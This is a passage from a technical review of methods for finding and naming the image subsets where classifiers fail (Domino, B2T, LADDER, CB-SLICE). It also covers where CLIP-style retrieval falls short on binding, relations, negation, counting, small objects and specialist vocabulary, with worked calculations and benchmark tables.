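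The four stop-sign photographs from earlier show why the subtraction is necessary. If a cluster consists of A and B, the two with the most snow, their average embedding is (0.54, 0.18, 0.80). This scores 0.54 for the snow query and 0.62 for the summer query, so without the subtraction Domino would describe the snowy cluster as summer. The average of all four photographs is (0.36, 0.36, 0.80). Subtracting it leaves (0.18, −0.18, 0), which scores 0.18 for snow and −0.14 for summer.

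To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings in which they knew the weak slice. They trained classifiers on photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings after making a subclass rare, correlating an attribute with the label, or corrupting some of the labels. They fitted the clusters on validation data and scored them on separate test data. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the slice's name or a synonym ranked first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of the settings and in the top ten in 49% to 57%, depending on the type of slice.

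These results were a clear advance in 2022, but Stanford AI Lab wrote that Domino still missed more than 60% of the coherent slices. For slices due to a correlation, a much simpler method did better: sorting the images by label and prediction, without clustering. An image-only encoder also did as well as CLIP at finding slices in the trained photograph classifiers, so text may not be needed to form the clusters, though it is essential for naming them.

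Some clusters are too broad to name. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on their celebrity photographs, its top cluster contained 64% of all the people the classifier had missed, and a single concept is unlikely to account for so many errors. They also found that Domino's descriptions can be very generic. Other clusters have a pattern that is easy to see. Stanford AI Lab shows one cluster of car interiors and another of racing cars, both from a standard ImageNet classifier that was poor at recognising them as cars. These examples don't show whether people usually guess the right concept from such clusters.

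### B2T: keywords from captions

Domino can only return a phrase from its collection. Bias-to-Text (B2T), introduced by Kim, Mo and colleagues in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, gets its words from the images instead. A captioning model describes all the misclassified images of a class, and a keyword extractor picks out the common terms.

Many of these terms, such as "bird" in a class of birds, will be just as common in captions of correctly classified images. B2T therefore gives each keyword $a$ a CLIP score, its average similarity to the misclassified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones:

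$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}v_i\cdot t_a-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}v_i\cdot t_a=(\bar v_W-\bar v_C)\cdot t_a$$

Here $W$ and $C$ are the misclassified and correctly classified images, $\bar v_W$ and $\bar v_C$ are their average embeddings, and $t_a$ is the keyword's embedding. As in Domino's third step, the subtraction removes the part of the score that all images share, so keywords with different average scores become comparable.

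The main example is Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Among misclassified waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "species" and "bird" scored slightly below zero. The size of these scores suggests that they are in hundredths of a unit of cosine similarity. "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's label for that background, "land".

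Kim and colleagues support the score by reporting its correlation of −0.95 with what they call subgroup accuracy. They define subgroup accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a correctly classified image is more similar to the keyword than a misclassified one. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures are computed from the same similarities on the same images and would correlate strongly even if CLIP could not recognise bamboo.

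Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They had CLIP sort the training images into groups by keyword, then trained a new classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.4% on a blond-hair recognition task. Training with the datasets' own group labels gave almost the same results (89.9% and 90.0%), so the keywords seem to have picked out roughly the right images.

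B2T also found concepts that few people would have listed. In Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries at different income levels, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave", because wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark rooms. For toilet seats it was "hole", which points to squat toilets. In ImageNet, the classifier tended to mistake ants for bees when the picture included a flower. Keywords still need interpreting, because they may not describe the images literally.

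The captioning model limits what B2T can find. Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach" where these mattered. Only one produced "lake", and it missed "ocean", which three of the others found. Using several captioning models would help with everyday photographs, but Kim and colleagues warn that models trained on web data may not write informative captions for medical and satellite images.

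### LADDER: hypotheses from a language model

B2T looks for what is present in the errors, which is a poor way to find a failure due to something absent. If a model misses pneumothoraces without a chest drain, the captions of the missed cases are unlikely to mention that there is no drain. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, reverse the comparison and look for what the correctly classified images have and the others lack. Their method works on one class at a time:

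1. Map the features of the model under test into the retrieval model's space, using the linear map of Moayeri and colleagues.
2. Subtract the average for the misclassified images from the average for the correct ones.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences, from captions or medical reports, whose embeddings best match this difference.
4. Give the sentences to a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, and ask it for hypotheses about the attributes on which the classifier relies. It also writes five test sentences for each attribute.
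5. Average the embeddings of the test sentences, score every image against the result, and check whether the images with low scores have an error rate at least 10% above that of the class.

The language model receives only text and has to identify what the sentences have in common, which can be more than a keyword. In a synthetic dataset where one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, it identified the boxes' positions as the cue. The prompt names the task but leaves out the dataset's name and words such as "water" or "tube" that would reveal the answer. The answers may still have been in GPT-4o's training data, because Waterbirds and the chest-drain problem are both famous examples of bias.

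Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on three datasets of photographs and three of medical images, with more than 200 classifiers. They measured Precision@10, which is the share of images from the known weak slice among the ten that a method places most confidently in a cluster. On the medical images, LADDER scored 50% higher than Domino and another clustering method, Facts.

In CXR-14, the chest X-ray dataset in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem, the classifier detected about 98% of the pneumothoraces that LADDER scored as having a chest tube and 31% of those LADDER scored as having none. The true gap is probably smaller. In their retraining experiments, Ghosh and colleagues used separate tube annotations to measure accuracy on pneumothoraces without tubes, and an ordinary classifier of the same type reached 60.3%.

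The fifth step may explain the difference, because LADDER scores the images with features from the model under test. If that model fails to recognise a pneumothorax, the image may score low against any sentence about a treated pneumothorax, whether or not the patient has a tube. The low-scoring group would then include errors of all kinds. LADDER's hypothesis about tubes was right, but an independent retrieval model or human labels would give a better estimate of the gap.

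### What medical text and specialised encoders add

General-purpose models encode little about X-rays, so medical slice discovery relies on encoders trained on medical images and their reports. Eyuboglu and colleagues got a Precision@10 of 0.77 with such an encoder, compared with 0.70 for the best image-only encoder, in tests using simulated classifiers on chest X-rays. LADDER uses one such encoder for chest X-rays and another for mammograms.

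The phrases come from medical reports, which need not describe the patients in the images. Ghosh and colleagues searched CXR-14 without its own reports, using sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a different hospital. Several of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes because radiologists routinely note them. Reports written by medical language models gave worse results than real ones.

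Some failures depend on facts that may not be visible in the image. Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the recorded details of correctly classified breast cancers and had it propose hypotheses from these details. Accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness in the image file. The researchers could check both against the records without a retrieval model.

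*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* adds text to the inputs that Domino clusters. It encodes the image, report and metadata with BioMedCLIP, a biomedical version of CLIP, concatenates the embeddings, and fits Domino's mixture model to the result. The experiments used MIMIC-CXR and induced three kinds of failure: a correlation between medical devices and the absence of pneumothorax, a shortage of side views of enlarged hearts, and wrong labels on 30% of the abnormal front views. Each score below is the best cluster's Precision@10, averaged over 100 repetitions.

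| Input to the clustering | Correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and report | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No clustering (share of all errors) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

More text did not reliably help. Adding the report to the image improved the result only for the rare view, and when the labels were wrong, using all three inputs was worse than using the image alone. Metadata alone reached 0.91 for the rare view, but the metadata records the view, so an investigator could count the errors for each view instead. The test sets were also small, with 300 images each, 60 of them from the weak slice.

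The reports were more consistently useful for naming the failure. The framework finds words that are more common in the reports of a high-error cluster than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. It found "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side views. For the mislabelled front views it found "portable", which helps only if the reader knows that portable machines take X-rays from the front. Without clustering, the same analysis of the mislabelled data found only "normal".

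### Models that predict concepts first

In all these methods, a second model supplies the explanation, and that explanation may have little to do with how the model under test reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It takes the misclassified images and calculates which concepts would change the predicted class most if altered. It then clusters the images by the model's confidence in those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that matter most for membership in it.

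Across four datasets, its Precision@10 was between 0.78 and 1.00. On Waterbirds, with the bottleneck model's two parts trained together, it scored 0.83 and Domino scored 0.62. Its explanations also covered more than the familiar problem of backgrounds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, and one cluster of errors consisted of landbirds it had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. That misjudgment led to errors because 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. By contrast, for a group of misclassified women in the celebrity photographs, B2T's keywords included "native" and Domino's included "man".

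For unlabelled concepts, though, CB-SLICE has the same limitation as an ODD. It needs a complete set of concept labels for training and cannot name a concept outside that set. To examine an existing classifier, users also have to build a bottleneck model on top of it or train a new one.

### Testing on images that did not suggest the concept

Concepts drawn from errors can be new, but the images that suggested them are poor evidence that the concepts are linked to errors. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on every kind of image, and an investigator tries 1,000 concepts that each appear in 20 images. About 43 of the concepts will show an error rate of 25% or more by chance. A method that searches for phrases associated with errors will rank these concepts highest, even though their error rate on new images would average 10%.

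B2T is vulnerable to this problem because it extracts and scores its keywords on the same validation images. Chegini and Feizi split the errors in half and took the backgrounds from only one half, but calculating an error rate also requires the images that the model got right. It is safer to divide all the labelled images in two before looking at any errors, then use one part to find concepts and the other to measure the error gap.

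A list written in advance avoids most of this problem, since the errors didn't influence what went into it. Picking the worst of 162 combinations is still a form of selection, but it matters little when each combination covers thousands of photographs, as it did for hats. The split is most damaging for rare concepts, because if only 40 images show a concept, about 20 are left for discovering it and 20 for the test.

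## How accurate the retrieved sets are

How well a text query works depends mostly on the concept. In a collection of portraits, CLIP finds almost all the men, but it is wrong for about four in five of the people it labels as bald.

These results come from tests that Gannamaneni and colleagues ran in 2023, when they introduced their non-linear prompt ensemble. They ran ViT-B/32, a small and widely used version of CLIP, on all the celebrity photographs in CelebA. Because CelebA has labels for 40 facial attributes, they could calculate precision and recall directly. They classified the photographs instead of ranking them, so the retrieved set for "bald" is every photograph that CLIP assigned to the bald prompts rather than the not-bald prompts.

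In the table, the rejection rate is how often CLIP left out a face that didn't show the concept. The last column gives the expected precision if 20% of the faces showed the concept.

| Concept | Prevalence | Recall | Rejection rate | Precision | Precision at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 41.7% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hat | 4.8% | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
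| Bald | 2.2% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Pale skin | 4.3% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Beards had the opposite problem to baldness. Precision was 0.69, but recall was only 0.10, so CLIP missed nine out of ten bearded faces.

Searches for pale skin failed in a different way. People disagree about who counts as pale, so some apparent mistakes may come from debatable labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, using the true labels, to see how well any single query could do. Even this classifier could not separate people with pale skin from the rest, so rewording the query would not have solved the problem.

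### Why rare concepts have low precision

CLIP rejects 94% of the faces with hair, which sounds good enough. The precision is low because there are so many of these faces. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $c$ the rejection rate. Out of $N$ images, the retrieved set contains $N\pi r$ that show the concept and $N(1-\pi)(1-c)$ that don't, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

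For baldness this gives

$$\frac{0.0224\times0.60}{0.0224\times0.60+0.9776\times0.06}=\frac{0.0134}{0.0134+0.0587}\approx0.19$$

CLIP retrieves about 2,700 of the 4,547 photographs of bald people, along with about 11,900 (6%) of the 198,052 photographs of people with hair. The retrieved set is therefore more than three times as large as the slice, and using its size to estimate prevalence would give 7.2% instead of 2.2%.

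If 20% of the faces were bald, the same recall and rejection rate would give a precision of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.048), or 0.71. Precision would be higher only because there would be fewer people with hair for CLIP to retrieve by mistake. At the actual prevalence, CLIP would have to reject 98.6% of the people with hair for even half the retrieved people to be bald.

Precision measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where the concept is more or less common. Recall $r$ and the rejection rate $c$ transfer better, as long as the images are similar. The odds that a retrieved image shows the concept are $r/(1-c)$ times the odds for a random image from the dataset. This factor, which measures how much the query helps, is 43 for eyeglasses and 10 for baldness, but only 1.8 for pale skin.

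Taking only the top of a ranking lowers recall but raises the rejection rate. Precision may well be much higher in the first 40 photographs for "bald" than in the full set of 14,600. But at any given recall and rejection rate, precision is lower for rarer concepts.

### Images that score high for every text

CLIP can rank images poorly for a text query even when it classifies them accurately. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning*, tested it on 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of people. CLIP chose correctly between "dog" and "person" for 99.5% of the photographs. But when the researchers ranked all 200 by CLIP's score for "person", many of the dogs ranked above many of the people.

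This can happen because some images have higher scores than others for almost any text. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.27 for "dog" and 0.24 for "person", while a photograph of a person scores 0.18 for "dog" and 0.22 for "person". Each image scores higher for the right word, so classification gets both right. But a ranking for "person" puts the dog first, because its score of 0.24 is higher than the person's 0.22.

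Wang and colleagues correct the ranking by comparing each image's score for the query with its scores for a fixed collection of other texts, such as the names of everyday objects. In tests on finding the object in a photograph that a phrase describes, this improved accuracy by about 6 points on average across three datasets. The tests covered only small groups of candidate regions, so the gain on a whole dataset could be different. The correction takes little computation, since it needs only a few more dot products with the stored embeddings.

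### Attributes attached to the wrong object

Gannamaneni and colleagues also tested CLIP on 19,090 pedestrians from Carla, a driving simulator that records what each pedestrian is wearing. CLIP chose the right shirt colour from seven options for 45% of the pedestrians, and the right trouser colour from eight options for 17%. Random guessing would get the trouser colour right 12.5% of the time.

The correlation between the predicted shirt colour and the predicted trouser colour was 0.90, probably because CLIP responded to the main colour in the picture, whichever garment the query named. It found only 6% of the blue trousers, for example. There was probably also a second problem, because the published precision and recall imply that CLIP labelled about 9,000 pairs of trousers as green, when only 801 were. The text for green trousers may have had a high average score.

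Simulated people look different from real ones, so the researchers also tested CLIP on images of 60 pedestrians from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and 63 from RailSem19, which has views from trains and trams. These datasets have no clothing labels, so two people judged whether each of CLIP's answers was plausible.

| | Carla | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 19,090 | 60 | 63 |
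| Gender correct | 71% | 92% | 89% |
| Shirt colour correct | 45% | 78% | 66% |
| Trouser colour correct | 17% | 48% | 50% |
| Correlation between the two colour predictions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The judges may account for part of the improvement, since accepting a plausible answer is easier than matching a fixed label. But trousers were still much harder than shirts, and the correlation remained high.

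Connecting an attribute with the right object is called attribute binding. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, offer a geometric explanation of why CLIP is bad at it. They argue that the best embedding for an image of two objects is the sum of the objects' embeddings, rescaled to length one. An attribute adds a small vector in the direction of its text embedding. If both colours suit both garments equally well, then

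$$v(\text{red shirt, blue trousers})\ \propto\ v_{\text{shirt}}+v_{\text{trousers}}+p\,t_{\text{red}}+q\,t_{\text{blue}}\ \propto\ v(\text{blue shirt, red trousers})$$

where $p$ and $q$ are small positive numbers. The sum contains both garments and both colours, but not which colour belongs to which garment. Kang and colleagues conclude that no amount of retraining can fix this as long as the model compares single vectors by cosine similarity.

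Lo (2026) disagrees in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*. Lo states the requirements slightly differently and shows that suitable vectors exist, so a model could in principle represent both content and binding. An encoder need not combine objects using the sum above.

Lo blames training for poor binding. Nearly every wrong caption in a batch describes a different scene, so a model can reject it by checking which words fit the image and ignoring how they go together. Lo proves that learning to bind can reduce the loss by at most about 0.69 times the share of wrong captions that contain the same words as the correct one in a different pairing. If one wrong caption in a million does, the reduction is at most about 0.0000007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that always guesses. Lo also found that, in the text encoders of 18 existing models, captions with swapped attributes were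 only 25% to 35% as far apart as Lo's geometric limit allows.

Lo's account seems more convincing because it explains the failure without ruling out vectors that have been shown to exist. It also implies that better training could help, but there has been little progress so far. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 encoders on 1,776 pairs of realistic generated images. The images in each pair differ in only 8% of their pixels on average, and each has its own caption. An encoder passes on a pair if both correct image-caption combinations score higher than both incorrect ones, which would happen by chance 16.7% of the time.

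When a single object changed colour, the encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the pairs. When two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 encoders passed 5.8% or fewer. The other, DreamLIP, which was trained on several detailed captions for each image, passed 18.6%.

Scores this far below chance show that the encoders have very little usable information about binding. Delisle and Perona take them as a sign that the encoders systematically match colours to the wrong objects, but an encoder with no such tendency will also fail if one of the two images scores higher for both captions, because one of the incorrect combinations will then have a high score.

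Across all types of change, the pass rate was 4.4% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 13.9% for the best version of SigLIP 2, both below chance. Jina-embeddings-v4, one of the newer embedding models built on a multimodal language model, also did no better than chance. The test did not include Clipstral or Gemini Embedding 2.

These pairs are harder than a typical dataset search, where the images differ in many ways. Binding matters most when the dataset contains many images with the right parts in the wrong arrangement. A query for red hats, for instance, may retrieve people in black hats and red coats.

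Models that process the image and text together do better, but they are also unreliable. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), they got more than 88% of cases right when two objects swapped attributes, but their accuracy fell sharply when the same attributes appeared on more than one object.

### Relations between objects

"A mug on a table" and "a mug under a table" mention the same objects, so an encoder that mostly registers which objects are present will give them similar embeddings. Words such as "left of" also don't match any region of the image. Kang and colleagues suggest that training puts more weight on words that refer to something visible.

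The What's Up benchmark has photographs of two objects in different arrangements. Delisle and Perona broke down CLIP ViT-B/32's results by preposition. When CLIP chose a caption for a photograph, it was right for 92.2% of the "on" photographs but only 22.3% of the "under" ones, because the text with "on" tended to score higher whatever the photograph showed. A search does the reverse and chooses photographs for a caption. On that task CLIP was close to the 50% expected by chance, picking the right photograph 49.8% of the time for "left of" and 51.7% for "right of".

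Newer encoders do almost no better. On the stricter test, which requires every comparison to be right, CLIP ViT-B/32 passed 2.2% of the What's Up pairs and the best version of SigLIP 2 passed 4.2%.

Kang and colleagues kept a separate embedding for each patch of the image and each word of the text, then used a small network to score the whole grid of similarities between them. On a four-way version of What's Up, accuracy rose from 30.5% with ordinary CLIP to 63.7%. But a 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 patches of the size they used, so the stored embeddings would take up almost 200 times as much space.

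Queries about relations can still work when the objects alone are enough to find the right images. "A person riding a horse" will probably retrieve riders, because people who appear with horses are often riding them. The same query is less useful for telling riders from people standing next to a horse.

### Counting

The geometry Kang and colleagues describe may also explain why counting is hard. If each hat adds the same vector, three hats give a longer sum than one hat, but rescaling the embedding to unit length removes the difference. When the picture contains other objects, the extra hats turn the embedding slightly towards "hat", but a single large hat could have the same effect.

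In *CompoSET*, 100 of the image pairs differ only in the number of some object. The encoders failed mainly on changes in quantity, position, and most actions and states. They had some success only with a few kinds of change in appearance.

*Highlighting What Matters* (2025) reports a similar weakness in retrieving ordinary photographs. Each query in its benchmark, COCO-Facet, is about a single attribute, such as the number of people, a material or a gesture. Every retrieval model did worse on these queries than on full captions from the same collection. The paper attributes this to image embeddings representing the main subject but leaving out the quantity and details of objects.

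Using a prompt to focus the image embedding on the queried attribute gave better results than the other methods for seven of the eight attributes. However, these embeddings do not suit every query, and a new attribute would normally require embedding the images again.

### Negation

Captions usually describe what is in a picture, not what is missing. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a negation word in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large public training set. Training on such captions therefore does little to teach CLIP the difference between "a dog" and "no dog".

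Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, measured the problem with a benchmark called NegBench. In one task, the model must choose the correct description of a photograph from four options. On a set of everyday photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said that something was absent. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. CLIP tended to choose sentences such as "This image does not include a dog" for pictures of dogs, because the word "dog" matched the image.

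Larger versions of CLIP did no better overall, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, another recent encoder. Two medical models had the same problem. When the options included a negation, BioMedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays fell by 15.8 points and CONCH's fell by 33.2 points.

NegBench's retrieval test can make errors with negation look less serious, because a model can ignore the negated part of a caption and still usually find the right photograph from the rest. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a phrase such as "there is no dog" to the captions of everyday photographs, three versions of CLIP lost only 7 to 8 points of recall@5. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism. A version of CLIP trained on negated captions gained 3 to 4 points on NegBench's retrieval measures, but was only marginally better than the original when a multimodal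 language model judged the retrieved images.

Kim, Choi and colleagues designed a test in which a model cannot score well by ignoring the negation. For a query such as "a car is present but no traffic light", every candidate photograph contains a car, and some also contain a traffic light. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% if all the correct photographs come first and about 50% for a random order when half the photographs are correct. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 63.2%, and a much larger model from the newer SigLIP 2 family did no better, at 61.5%.

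They also give a reason training doesn't solve the problem. Let $\alpha$ be how strongly an image shows a traffic light, which is zero if there is none and positive otherwise. Let $\beta$ be how far the query's embedding points in the direction of traffic lights. The traffic light then adds $\alpha\beta$ to the score, which lowers the score only if $\beta$ is negative. But the photographs that match the query contain no traffic lights, so $\alpha$ is zero and $\beta$ has no effect on their scores. Training the model to raise those scores therefore never pushes $\beta$ below zero.

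This argument covers only the part of the loss that pulls matching pairs together. The part that pushes mismatched pairs apart could make $\beta$ negative. Kim, Choi and colleagues reply that a model trained this way would mostly learn a general response to the word "without", because every such caption contains that word but few mention any particular object.

Their solution is to score the unwanted concept separately and subtract its score. This raised SigLIP 2 from 61.5% to 87.1%, compared with 78.6% when the unwanted concept was only removed from the query's embedding. The improvement supports a similar rule from Moayeri and colleagues, who required a low score for each unwanted concept.

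The separate query must still have high recall, especially if the concept is common. For example, about 80% of the patients in the pneumothorax cases have a chest drain. If a query for drains were as accurate as the one for eyeglasses in CelebA, with a recall of 0.86 and a rejection rate of 0.98, the "no drain" set would contain 30.8% of all cases, made up of 19.6% without a drain and 11.2% with a drain that the query missed. More than a third of the set would therefore have a drain.

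### Small and hidden details

An encoder summarises the whole image in one vector, and large objects tend to influence that vector more. *CLAY* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this bias in CLIP's image encoder and warns that the embedding may not fully capture small objects. If a detail is missing from the embedding, no query can retrieve the image by that detail.

The usual benchmarks hardly test whether encoders can recognise small details, because their labels describe the main content of the image. Csákány therefore used 191 photographs, with an average size of 2,246 by 1,583 pixels, and gave the encoders several captions for each. All the captions for a photograph describe the same scene, but only one is right about a small detail. Even recent encoders scored close to chance on this test. They also scored close to chance when a plain grey square replaced the photograph, so they could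 not pick out the right caption from its wording alone.

*SORCE* (2025) offers a larger benchmark for the same problem. It has 1,023 images, each with a description of one inconspicuous object that usually takes up less than 10% of the picture.

The CelebA results are a best case for accessories because the photographs are centred on a face, where glasses are large and in plain view. In a street scene, glasses may be tiny or hidden behind another person.

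### Specialist and ambiguous words

Sometimes the concept is easy to see but the retrieval model does not connect it with the word in the query. For *INQUIRE*, Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) collected 250 queries from ecologists and other specialists and searched for them in five million wildlife photographs. Mean average precision over the first 50 results was 7.5% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 34.2% for the best model, a large version of SigLIP.

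The gain is large, but the best score is still low. One reason is that the average query matches only about 130 photographs, or one in 38,000. The benchmark also leaves out queries that were too easy. For some queries, the annotators checked only the top results of one encoder, so correct matches that other encoders found may count as mistakes.

Vendrow and colleagues studied the effect of vocabulary by having each model reorder a fixed set of 100 photographs per query. A random order scored 22.1% on average.

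| Model | Queries with scientific terms | Other queries |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.8% | 31.6% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 38.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 60.4% |

One query was "Axanthism in a green frog". Axanthism is a lack of yellow pigment, which makes the frog look blue. A model that does not associate the word with blue frogs may rank ordinary green frogs first and do worse than a random order. SigLIP was much better than CLIP at both kinds of query, but the gap between the two kinds was no smaller. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which processes the query and the photograph together.

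BioCLIP, which trained mainly on images with species names, did better than SigLIP on queries about species. Over all the queries, however, it scored 5.0% in the full search, about half the score of an ordinary CLIP model of the same size. Queries about context, such as "leopard on a road", were among the easier ones for most general-purpose models.

Everyday words can also cause errors. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022) examined CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*. CLIP misclassified 96% of the images labelled "tusker" as other kinds of elephant, such as "Asian elephant", whose name contains the broader word "elephant". It labelled hot-air balloons as airships because the class name was just "balloon". "Fig" had the highest average score of all 1,000 classes, perhaps because captions often use it as an abbreviation of "figure".

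Ge and colleagues added broader and narrower terms to the class names, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 21.6% to 38.7% on the images where its answer changed with the prompt or when the image was mirrored. Trying several phrasings is also useful, because a query is probably unreliable if small changes in its wording change the results a lot.

### Which concepts are safe to query

Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that CLIP is better at recognising attributes that are likely to appear in captions. Results from later benchmarks are mostly consistent with this, but the concept should also be large enough to see and should not depend on how the parts of the image fit together. Newer encoders are clearly better with unusual subjects and vocabulary. For binding, relations and negation, it is safer to change the method than to wait for a better encoder.

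| Type of concept | Example | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Common and clearly visible | Eyeglasses in a portrait, an animal on a road | Use a single text query |
| Clearly visible but rare | Baldness | Use only the top of the ranking and expect many wrong images |
| Attribute of one object among several | Blue trousers | Crop to the object, then query the attribute |
| Absence | A street with no traffic light | Query the object and take the images with low scores |
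| Small detail in a large scene | A pedestrian's hat | Crop before encoding |
| Technical term | Axanthism | Describe what it looks like, such as "a blue frog" |
| Relation or exact number | A mug to the left of a plate, three people | Use object locations or human labels |
| Attribute that people disagree about | Pale skin | Define it first, then label images by hand |

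## Which images the ranking favours

Even if every retrieved image shows the concept, the retrieved set may not represent the slice. The images that best match the query come first, and the model under test may do better or worse on these than on the rest of the slice.

In the stop-sign example, the model misses the sign in 55 of the 100 photographs with snow. Suppose the sign is large and central in 40 of these photographs, and the model misses 2 of them (5%). In the other 60, the sign is small, near the edge or partly covered, and the model misses 53 (88%). An investigator takes the first 20 photographs in the ranking. All of them show snow, so the precision is 100%, but if 19 have large, central signs, the model misses only about 2 of the 20 (10%). With so few images, the investigator can't distinguish this from the 5% error rate on photographs without snow, even though the true gap is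 50 points.

To write this generally, let $e_i$ be 1 if the model is wrong on image $i$ of the slice and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the search selects the image and 0 otherwise. Then, over the slice,

$$\text{error rate on selected images}-\text{error rate on slice}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e,w)}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is the share of the slice that the search selects. In the example, the covariance is 0.02 − 0.55 × 0.20 = −0.09, and dividing by 0.20 gives −45 points. With random selection the expected covariance is zero, but a ranking offers no such guarantee.

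### How much the choice of images matters

Johnson and colleagues measured this effect when they checked their participants' guesses about an object detector. For each class, they compared the detector's success on all the photographs with its success on the 100 that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of [class]".

| Class | Detected in CLIP's top 100 | Detected in the whole class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
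| Broccoli | 88% | 58% | +30 points |
| Giraffe | 98% | 83% | +15 points |
| Airplane | 88% | 76% | +12 points |
| Train | 81% | 73% | +8 points |
| Skis | 62% | 74% | −12 points |

Researchers suspect CLIP gives its highest scores to iconic views, in which nothing hides the object. But the top-ranked photographs of skis were harder than average, so an investigator can't assume the bias always goes in the same direction.

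This is why their reference set was the top 100 images for the class instead of the whole class. The two biases cancel if the ranking changes the error rate equally in both sets. They would not cancel in the stop-sign example, because the weakness is concentrated in the hard photographs, which both sets would mostly leave out.

Johnson and colleagues also tried ranking each photograph by how much better it fitted a query such as "a photo of a giraffe with zebras" than "a photo of a giraffe", instead of by its raw similarity to the first query. In a small test with five queries, the share of retrieved images that matched rose from 48% to 75%. However, the detector's accuracy on the matching images was 30% with the new ranking and 47% with the old one. A person had confirmed the matches in both cases, so the 17-point difference comes from which matching images each ranking put first. The researchers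 warn that the new ranking may make the detector look worse than it is.

The easy images at the top of the ranking may also help explain why Gao and colleagues saw low failure rates for generic queries in their interactive tool, AdaVision.

### Large, central and familiar examples

The score compares the query with the whole image, so other content can lower it, as the fir trees did for photograph B in the earlier example. Large objects have the most influence. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) took everyday photographs containing four objects and checked which object's name best matched the image embedding. Across six CLIP-type models, the best match was the largest object 45% to 51% of the time and the smallest 10% to 12%. If size made no difference, each would be 25%. The encoder divides the image into patches and combines them using attention. A large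 object covers more patches and receives more of the attention.

An object's position in the image matters too. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, gave 17 models photographs of two objects and four possible descriptions of what they contained. CLIP ViT-B/32 chose correctly for 63% of the photographs with the main object near the centre and 32% of the others. A version of SigLIP fell from 97% to 70%, and every model lost at least 17 percentage points. The off-centre objects might also have been harder to see, so the researchers placed objects of fixed size on plain textures. The difference remained. The separate patches still contained information about objects near the edge, but the final embedding lost much of it.

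Standard preprocessing makes this worse for wide images. It shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square, so a photograph twice as wide as it is high loses half its area. No query can find a pedestrian in the part cut off. Searching for a particular object with an image as the query has the same bias. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) found that whole-image embeddings worked well for big, centred objects and poorly for small or off-centre ones.

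The ranking can also depend on what usually accompanies the concept. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often pairs of words appear together in CLIP's training captions, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

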